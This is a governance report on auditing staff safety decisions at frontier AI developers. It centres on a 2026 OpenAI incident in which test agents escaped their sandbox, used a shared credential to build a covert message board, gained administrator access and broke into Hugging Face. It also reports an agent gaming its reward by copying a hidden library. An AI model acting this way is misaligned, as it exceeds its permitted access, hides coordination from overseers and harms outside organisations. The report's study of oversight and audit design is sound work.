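# Auditing and incentives for safety-relevant decisions by staff at frontier AI developers

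## Which staff decisions bear on safety, and what goes wrong with them?

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Inside each company, a fairly small group of specialists makes safety-relevant decisions, meaning choices that change the chance of serious harm from a model. They decide which safety tests a new model must go through, how to report the results, which safeguards to leave on during an experiment, and whether something odd in the logs warrants an urgent alert. Most of their colleagues lack the expertise to judge these decisions, and few people outside the company see them.

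A company that wants its specialists to decide well can check their decisions more often. It can also change what they gain and lose by deciding badly, through pay, deferred pay, job security and protection for people who report problems. Economists have theories about how far one approach can replace the other, and there is some evidence from other industries. Nobody appears to have published a test of the combination inside an AI developer, so conclusions about AI must be inferred from work elsewhere and from AI developers' own accidents. In one unusually well-documented accident at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

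### The decisions, from training to release

A new model first learns from an enormous body of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks in "training environments", a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Staff have to filter out faulty environments because they reinforce bad behaviour. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup and copied the original, and training reinforced the trick because it was rewarded. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave another agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent responded by trying to break into one of the few tools it could reach.

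Specialists then choose evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, and decide how long the model may work and which safeguards stay on. They have a decent reason to turn safeguards off, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with safeguards off. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of those tasks, and the dataset's creators say that some may have no solution. The seemingly routine decision to keep unsolved tasks in the test mattered a good deal, since they made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

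Reporting the results takes judgement too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, most of the agents already had the correct answer through cheating, and the company's grader did not check how they had got it. An analyst who reported only the score would have presented cheating as hacking skill.

Another specialist decides which passwords the agents hold and which networks they can reach. OpenAI gave many research workloads the same shared credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Without hacking anything, agents used that credential to leave each other notes, and the notes grew into a message board. In late June they found a flaw that let them use the same credential to gain administrator access.

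When an alert goes off, someone classifies the incident and decides whether to stop the run. At the end, someone approves the release, usually after an internal committee has looked at the evidence.

The decision to release a model gets the attention, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call it the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want a named owner for the earlier ones, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, because the model that did most of the hacking was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release decision at which anyone could have caught the problem. European Union law has a similar gap. Its duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have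 prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### Why these decisions are hard to supervise

Monitoring means continuous observation of work, for example through logs and automatic alerts. An audit is a later, independent check of a decision or process against a stated standard. The audit rate, *p*, is the share of decisions that auditors examine. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that auditors will find the fault when they examine an unsafe decision. If auditors examine one decision in ten and find the fault in half of the unsafe ones they examine, they will catch one unsafe decision in twenty.

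Two more quantities describe the employee's incentives. Temptation, *g*, is what a person gains by acting unsafely, such as a bonus or a free weekend. The stake, *L*, is what that person loses if caught, such as pay, shares, career or reputation. Roughly, a bigger stake should let a company check less.

This all assumes that a checker can recognise an unsafe decision, which is often doubtful with specialist staff. Managers can't see much of the effort these staff make. They can see that someone approved a batch of transcripts, but not whether that person read them. After the break-in, OpenAI's own review covered millions of model runs, far more than any manager could read.

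Competent people also disagree about how to interpret an agent's behavior. An agent that probes the network during a hacking test might be escaping or doing what the test asks. OpenAI acknowledges that finding hidden shortcuts can be just what one wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training.

Almost twelve weeks passed between 20 April, when agents first wrote an unauthorised file to Artifactory, and 11 July, when the intrusion into Hugging Face began. If most strange events come to nothing, a responder who dismisses them all will build up an excellent record. Hindsight also makes auditors look more capable. OpenAI tuned its review tools after the event to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so a reviewer in June, who did not yet know what to look for, would presumably have had a lower *d*.

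### Four causes of unsafe conduct

A specialist might skip a required test for several reasons, and an outsider would see only a missing test in each case. If she knows the model would fail and her bonus depends on the launch date, skipping the test is deliberate breach for gain. If she expects the model to pass and has a deadline on Monday, it is corner-cutting. If she thinks the test measures nothing useful, it is sincere disagreement about risk. If she misread a setting and believes the test ran, it is honest error.

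The remedies differ, though. More frequent audits or a larger stake should deter someone tempted to skip a test for a bonus or a deadline. They do little for someone who mistakenly thinks the test has already run, because she isn't choosing to skip it. Only a check by someone else, or better tools and working habits, will catch her mistake. When someone sincerely disagrees with running the test, the remedy depends on the rule. If the rule is explicit, a penalty may get her to run the test even if she thinks it pointless. If the rule leaves the decision to her judgement, there is nothing to penalise, and the company needs a second opinion and someone with the authority to settle the disagreement.

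Errors and failures of motive overlap somewhat in practice, because people choose how careful to be and incentives can affect that choice. But a company that blames every failure on motive will spend money on penalties and bonuses even where it needed a second person to check the work.

### What staff at OpenAI saw, and when

OpenAI has published a great deal about what its agents did between April and July, but only a few paragraphs about what its staff did, most of them in the technical report.

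| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on; OpenAI does not explain whom, if anyone, the team told |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the research network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
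| 5–7 July | Artifactory had crashed; responders found that someone or something had administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | They investigated, stopped the evaluation and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in |

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the unknown attacker had accessed OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

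Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a brief from a UN scientific panel, write that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until a July audit. According to OpenAI, an automatic alert set off an internal investigation on 19 July, so the "audit" was monitoring followed by incident response rather than a planned, independent check against a standard. The investigation found that agents had administrator control of a research computing cluster, and that files they had stored with an outside service included stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face recognised two of those credentials as ones it had already replaced after the attack.

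So staff did see the warning signs. One team had seen forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the breach, and the on-call responders had found the message board two weeks before it. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but both of these observations came earlier. The weak points were classification (deciding what an observation meant) and escalation (getting it to someone who could act on it). OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues did.

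OpenAI's planned fixes suggest that the on-call staff lacked clear rules. The company is writing severity levels that specify which agent behaviours require escalation, and clarifying who has the right to pause a run. Responders should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Without rules like these, an auditor in June would have had little to check the on-call decision against. OpenAI seems unsure how much blame to accept. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company's summary said early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, which implies that staff fell short of a standard, while the full report said they "could" have.

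### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, a phrase that could describe either misconduct or a mistake.

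The state also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state further alleges that on 20 September, with the new security measures in place, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If so, either the 30-minute rule did not cover that run or people did not follow it.

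Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. Anthropic's findings support his point about other labs. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But Pusateri's reply is about how models behave, and it doesn't address the charge that staff ignored warnings.

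### Which causes fit the evidence

Nothing published points to deliberate breach for gain. The complaint's introduction blames the company's culture and names no employee who profited.

The culture allegation is roughly one of corner-cutting. The restart on 7 July, two days after responders discovered an administrator-level compromise, is consistent with that, but equally consistent with an honest belief that the repairs were good enough. OpenAI mentions no deadline, though it would be unlikely to volunteer one. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the UN brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives overlooked "basic cybersecurity practices" as the immediate lesson, but people overlook such practices through either haste or ignorance.

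The 27 June decision could have come from sincere disagreement about risk. The responders knew about the message board, and someone judged that a hacking test producing hacking-like traffic could continue. OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice, so this explanation is a guess.

Honest error has the most direct support, because two groups had information that the responsible leaders lacked. But almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, for which honest error is the least damaging explanation. Independent investigators have not supplied the missing evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but they studied the agents rather than staff decisions, and they covered only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the May sighting. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own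 processes. The on-call log for 27 June and the evaluation schedule would help to distinguish haste from misjudgement, and the lawsuit may eventually lead to the disclosure of such records.

An auditor from outside the on-call team would have had two weeks after 27 June to review the decision and stop the run before agents entered Hugging Face. The review would have helped by catching a mistake. There is little sign that the threat of punishment would have changed the original advice, unless the records turn out to show that someone was in a hurry.

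## How closely do AI developers check these decisions now?

Most listed companies have an internal audit function, a team of employees who check how well their colleagues manage risk and whether the company's controls work. The team reports to the board of directors, which makes it harder for managers to hide what it finds. Most frontier developers seem not to have such a team. They rely on internal committees and on outside specialists who test their models. Since March 2026, a few outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI for days or weeks at a time. They have looked mainly at AI agents and the software that monitors them, and only a little at what staff do.

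### The three lines model and the case for internal audit

Companies often divide risk management according to the three lines model. The people who make the product are the first line and are mainly responsible for its risks. Risk, security and compliance staff are the second line, and they help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. Internal audit is the third line. It stays out of daily operations and tells the board how well everyone else is managing risk.

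*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*, an article by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, claims that dividing roles among three lines can expose risks that nobody is covering. At an AI developer, a researcher who sets up a hacking test would belong to the first line, and the team that reads the alerts would probably belong to the second. Internal auditors, the third line, would later check whether the alert rules made sense, whether the responders followed them, and whether anyone told the company's leaders. OpenAI's detection of forbidden internet access in May appears to involve such a gap, since the company has not explained whose job it was to act.

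In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) argues that boards need internal audit because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them that risk is low, but they also need the head of internal audit to tell them whether the method behind that assessment is sound. Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. It fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because directors felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it's hard to tell what internal audit would have changed.

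Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a separate team that reports directly to the board. The term causes confusion because it could also describe one researcher rereading another's evaluation before a release, even though both researchers answer to the same managers and face the same launch date.

Such a team could examine how a developer decides which evaluations to run, and whether it has left any out. It could sit in when staff discuss the results, because the people who run the tests have often built the model too and want it released. It could also check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. He worried that staff facing an expensive pause would persuade themselves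 that the safeguards were adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, so an auditor there would now have a weaker standard to apply.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These links are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Fraud is also much easier to define than a careless evaluation.

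Schuett concedes that auditors would slow things down, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. The shortage looks like the hardest of these problems to fix, because even a large audit team without that expertise could have a very low detection rate, *d*.

### What to audit, and how often

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes four choices involved in setting one up.

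| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model itself; the systems around it, such as access controls and alerts; governance, meaning who decides and who can overrule them | Model audits give the most direct view of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longer, but can miss technical failures |
| Who does it | Employees; employees with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the systems and keep secrets in the building. Outsiders look more independent |
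| How often | Yearly; every three or six months; after a trigger; continuously, using software | Frequent audits give fresher findings and take more of the audited teams' time |
| What auditors may see | Policies and organisation charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, code and the model's weights | Sensitive material supports firmer conclusions but raises the risk of a leak |

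Staff decisions mostly fall under systems and governance. Gomez and colleagues warn against auditing governance alone, citing Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and an incident-handling policy but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only the policies might well have been satisfied. To find out what people did, auditors need incident records and interviews. Companies tend to guard both because they can be embarrassing.

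Restricted access also limits what outside specialists can conclude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. A reviewer working this way can catch bad reasoning but would have trouble noticing a wrong answer given in good faith.

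Audits can also be too slow. Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, but OpenAI's agents went from their first unauthorised file to the Hugging Face intrusion in under twelve weeks. Gomez and colleagues describe a faster audit, called a rapid review, that takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had started one on 26 May, when a team first saw the message board, it would have finished between 7 and 21 July, so it might not have finished before the intrusion began on 11 July. A rapid review started after the 27 June alert would not have finished until August.

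Formal audits at this pace can show why a company handles warnings badly, but they can't be relied on to stop a particular run. Reliably stopping one takes monitoring, or a second person who reviews an on-call decision the same afternoon.

Software could in principle audit continuously, so staff would spend less time finding records. Gomez and colleagues think this suits logs and access controls best, but it needs a lot of engineering, and someone then has to audit the software. For auditing as a whole, they favour a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. That seems sensible for auditing specialist staff, since insiders can see the most sensitive records and outsiders can supply expertise that the audit team lacks.

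### Who reviews decisions inside the companies

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board can overrule them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove some of the directors. The 2025 version of the policy gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. At Google DeepMind, the 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework had internal councils approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous threshold. One is the Responsibility and Safety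 Council, which Schuett described as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI principles.

All of these bodies depend on files that specialists prepare. If someone classed an incident as minor in June, a committee that meets in August may never hear of it.

Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, though he noted that one might exist under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' wider governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. A company may have set up an audit function since then, or may have one it hasn't announced. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, and internal audit is standard in listed companies, but Alphabet's auditors may or may not look at model safety.

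The companies invite outsiders to test their models, but their frameworks commit them to this only loosely. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A manager in a hurry could skip external evaluation and still comply with either wording.

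### Outside evaluators inside the building

Most outside evaluators test a model through the same kind of interface customers use. They learn what the model can do, but very little about whether anyone at the company reads the alerts. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee. They can inspect internal systems and documents and talk to staff.

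| Assessor and company | Date | People and time | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Three people, six days on site | How agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents |
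| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed November 2026 | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended |

These are small numbers. If everyone worked full time, the three visits so far would total at most about 65 working days, while Apollo's team would put in roughly 500.

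In METR's pilot at Anthropic, just one person found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a harder time. OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Even very capable people can therefore miss a large share of the problems on a short visit.

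METR and Redwood, which examined OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, got what they called a deep level of access, including to code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not disclose those redactions on their own, though they said they expected more transparency next time. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

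### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Altman then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the day California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will publish some findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work is therefore closer to technical help than to an audit.

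Apollo's publication terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes at length, are better than those of the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

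The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

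This matters a lot for assessing staff decisions, but not much for assessing a model's behavior, which Apollo can test. Suppose an engineer thinks her colleagues dismissed an alert too quickly. The logs will show that they closed it, but she may be the only person who knows that nobody investigated it first, and she could not tell the assessors without her employer knowing.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the investigators see. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

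OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

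Her reply is reasonable as far as models are concerned. But Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The broader monitoring test might touch on how staff respond to alerts, depending on what METR and OpenAI agree to. Transluce's second visit, planned for 2027, would come closest, because OpenAI intends to give it information on how evaluation results feed into release decisions.

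### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, describes a broader task than those in OpenAI's four agreements. Evaluators would follow the decisions that govern how Anthropic builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. They could also report incidents. This is fairly close to an audit of safety-relevant decisions. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

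Anthropic says that many details are still being worked out, so it is hard to say how much of this will happen. Critics have mainly questioned Accenture's independence. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now and says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic has been discussing a role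 for METR, which would use its own money.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse, and would take serious unresolved problems to the board. When examining a monitoring system, they would also check whether people escalate and review its warnings properly, which makes that part of the assessment an audit of staff. That audit would have covered both the May sighting and the 27 June decision at OpenAI.

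*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how far to trust an outside audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The visits so far appear to be at or below the lowest level, but it would be unfair to expect more, because their organisers described them as pilots and incident investigations.

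### What the law requires

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have rules relevant to these checks. Only Illinois clearly requires a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with its legal duties.

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to decide who is responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. This is the job of an internal audit function, but as Gomez and colleagues point out, the Code leaves the structure and staffing to the company. The Code also calls for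 qualified independent outsiders to evaluate models, but these evaluations again concern models more than people.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The two laws differ in how far they protect employees who report problems, and neither provides for outside checks on a sample of decisions.

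Illinois' SB 315, passed in 2026, goes further. It requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance independently (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The same section requires developers to publish a safety framework, so the auditor would work partly from a document that the company wrote. A vague framework would give the auditor little to enforce, but if it set clear severity levels and deadlines for escalation, the auditor could sample incidents and check whether staff followed it.

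Congress could override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law without an audit requirement, American developers would be left with only voluntary promises.

The main such promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.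 A company that can set an audit's scope can exclude its most questionable decisions without breaking any promise.

### Audit rates, detection rates and sanctions

No frontier developer appears to have published an audit rate for staff decisions. To calculate one, a company would have to count its safety-relevant decisions, such as classing an incident as minor or waiving a test, and work out what share an independent person reviewed. OpenAI's review of millions of model runs after the break-in doesn't provide this rate, because it covered the actions of agents, not staff decisions. The embedded assessments don't provide it either.

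Little is known about detection rates either. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI comes closest to measuring them. Its researchers looked for ways around the monitoring and found some, but this doesn't show what share of unsafe actions would go undetected, let alone how often an auditor would spot a bad decision by a person. A company could measure how often auditors do so by giving them a set of old decisions, some known to be unsafe, and counting how many of the unsafe ones they caught.

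The third unknown is the stake, *L*. Companies rarely discuss discipline in public, often for good legal reasons, and no published account of the Hugging Face break-in appears to mention whether anyone lost pay or a job over it. OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outside evaluators. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, OpenAI's remaining staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but have no comparable public example of anyone being punished for dismissing an alert.

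## How much auditing does deterrence require in theory?

Economists have worked out how the audit rate (*p*), the detection rate (*d*), the stake (*L*) and the temptation (*g*) are related. In 1968 Gary Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice, in which a person weighs the gain from an offence against the possible losses. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, restate his model as an expected payoff equal to the gain minus the product of the punishment and the chance of detection.

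A specialist's expected loss from an unsafe decision is *p* × *d* × *L*, and audits deter her if this is at least as large as her gain:

*p* × *d* × *L* ≥ *g*

The lowest audit rate that works is *g* divided by (*d* × *L*).

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a specialist can waive a safety test and earn a $100,000 bonus for an on-time launch. If auditors catch her, she loses $500,000 in salary, shares and future earnings. Auditors who examine such a decision notice the fault half the time. To deter her, the company has to audit 100,000 / (0.5 × 500,000), or 40%, of these decisions. If it trains its auditors to notice the fault 80% of the time, auditing 25% is enough.

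Now suppose a rival would hire her the next day, so she loses only $150,000. If *d* is 0.5, her expected loss is $75,000 even when the company audits every decision. That is less than the bonus, so no audit rate can deter her. With the better auditors, the company would have to examine 83% of decisions to deter her.

These figures assume that she keeps the bonus after auditors catch her. If the company cancels it, she also loses the $100,000, and the required rate in the original case falls from 40% to 33%. With the rival waiting, no rate was high enough to deter her before, but 80% now is. Taking back the gain can therefore lower the required rate considerably when she has little else to lose.

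The company also can't observe how much each employee stands to gain from misconduct. An audit rate of 40% deters everyone who would gain $100,000 or less, but deterring a colleague who stands to gain $200,000 from the launch would require a rate of 80%.

### Why random audits beat a fixed schedule

Suppose the same company makes 100 such decisions a year and can afford 40 audits. If it picks the 40 at random, each decision has a 40% chance of an audit, and the specialist has no reason to waive a test on any of them. If it announces that it will audit everything decided before the end of May, she can waive tests from June onwards with no chance of an audit. The fixed schedule also wastes money on the earlier decisions, because she would expect to lose $250,000 by waiving a test on one of them, when an expected loss of $100,000 would have stopped her.

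Robert Townsend studied a similar problem in 1979, in which one party knows how a venture turned out and the other has to pay to check. In the simplest contract, the second party checks every report of a bad result and no others. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the analysis to random checks in 1989 and found that these generally do better. If checking some reports of bad results is enough to make lying unprofitable, checking the rest only adds cost.

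Random audits don't have to cover every kind of report at the same rate. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves, like a benefits office that asks applicants about their savings. The agency announces a separate audit rate for each kind of report. In near-optimal schemes, it doesn't audit reports that bring in little, and it sets the rates on the others so that no lie pays much better than another. At an AI developer, few people would gain by falsely classing an incident as serious, since that stops their own work, so auditors could spend most of their time on incidents that staff classed as minor.

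Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before it chooses its audit rates. But that result assumes a very large number of applicants, each too unimportant to affect the overall pattern. This assumption fits poorly for a safety team of a dozen people who talk to each other regularly, and an auditor who suddenly sees twice the usual number of "minor" incidents should take the increase into account when setting audit rates.

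Deterrence also requires that staff not know when the audits have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. For example, if a company's staff know that the year's 40 audits were finished by October, audits will not deter them in November.

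### When the auditor cannot commit

So far we have assumed that the company sticks to the audit rate it chooses, which may be hard. Auditing costs money, and if it deters everyone it finds nothing. A manager who sees a year of clean reports will be tempted to audit less.

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which an employee and an auditor each choose without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each audit costs the auditor $10,000 in time and effort, and catching an unsafe decision is worth $100,000 to her in bonus and reputation. The specialist's figures are the same as before, with *d* at 0.5. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) solves the standard version, in which every inspection of an offender succeeds. The steps for imperfect detection are as follows.

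1. Neither side can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the auditor always audits, the specialist behaves. The auditor is then wasting her time, so she stops. Once she stops, the specialist waives tests, and the auditor has a reason to start again.
2. The only stable outcome is therefore one in which both choose at random, and people only do that if their two options are equally good.
3. The specialist is indifferent when *p* × 0.5 × $500,000 equals $100,000. The audit rate is 40%, as before.
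4. The auditor is indifferent when the chance that a decision is unsafe, multiplied by 0.5 × $100,000, equals her $10,000 cost. So 20% of decisions are unsafe.

The last step does not depend on what the specialist gains or loses. If the company doubles her stake to $1 million, the auditor can audit half as often, and the specialist behaves exactly as unsafely as before.

| Invented case, auditor cannot commit | Audit rate | Unsafe decisions | Unsafe decisions nobody catches |
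|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Stake doubled to $1 million | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Detection rate raised to 0.8 | 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Cost of an audit halved to $5,000 | 40% | 10% | 8% |

Doubling the stake makes things slightly worse, because staff make just as many unsafe decisions while the auditor conducts fewer audits. Outcomes improve when catching people becomes easier or more rewarding for the auditor.

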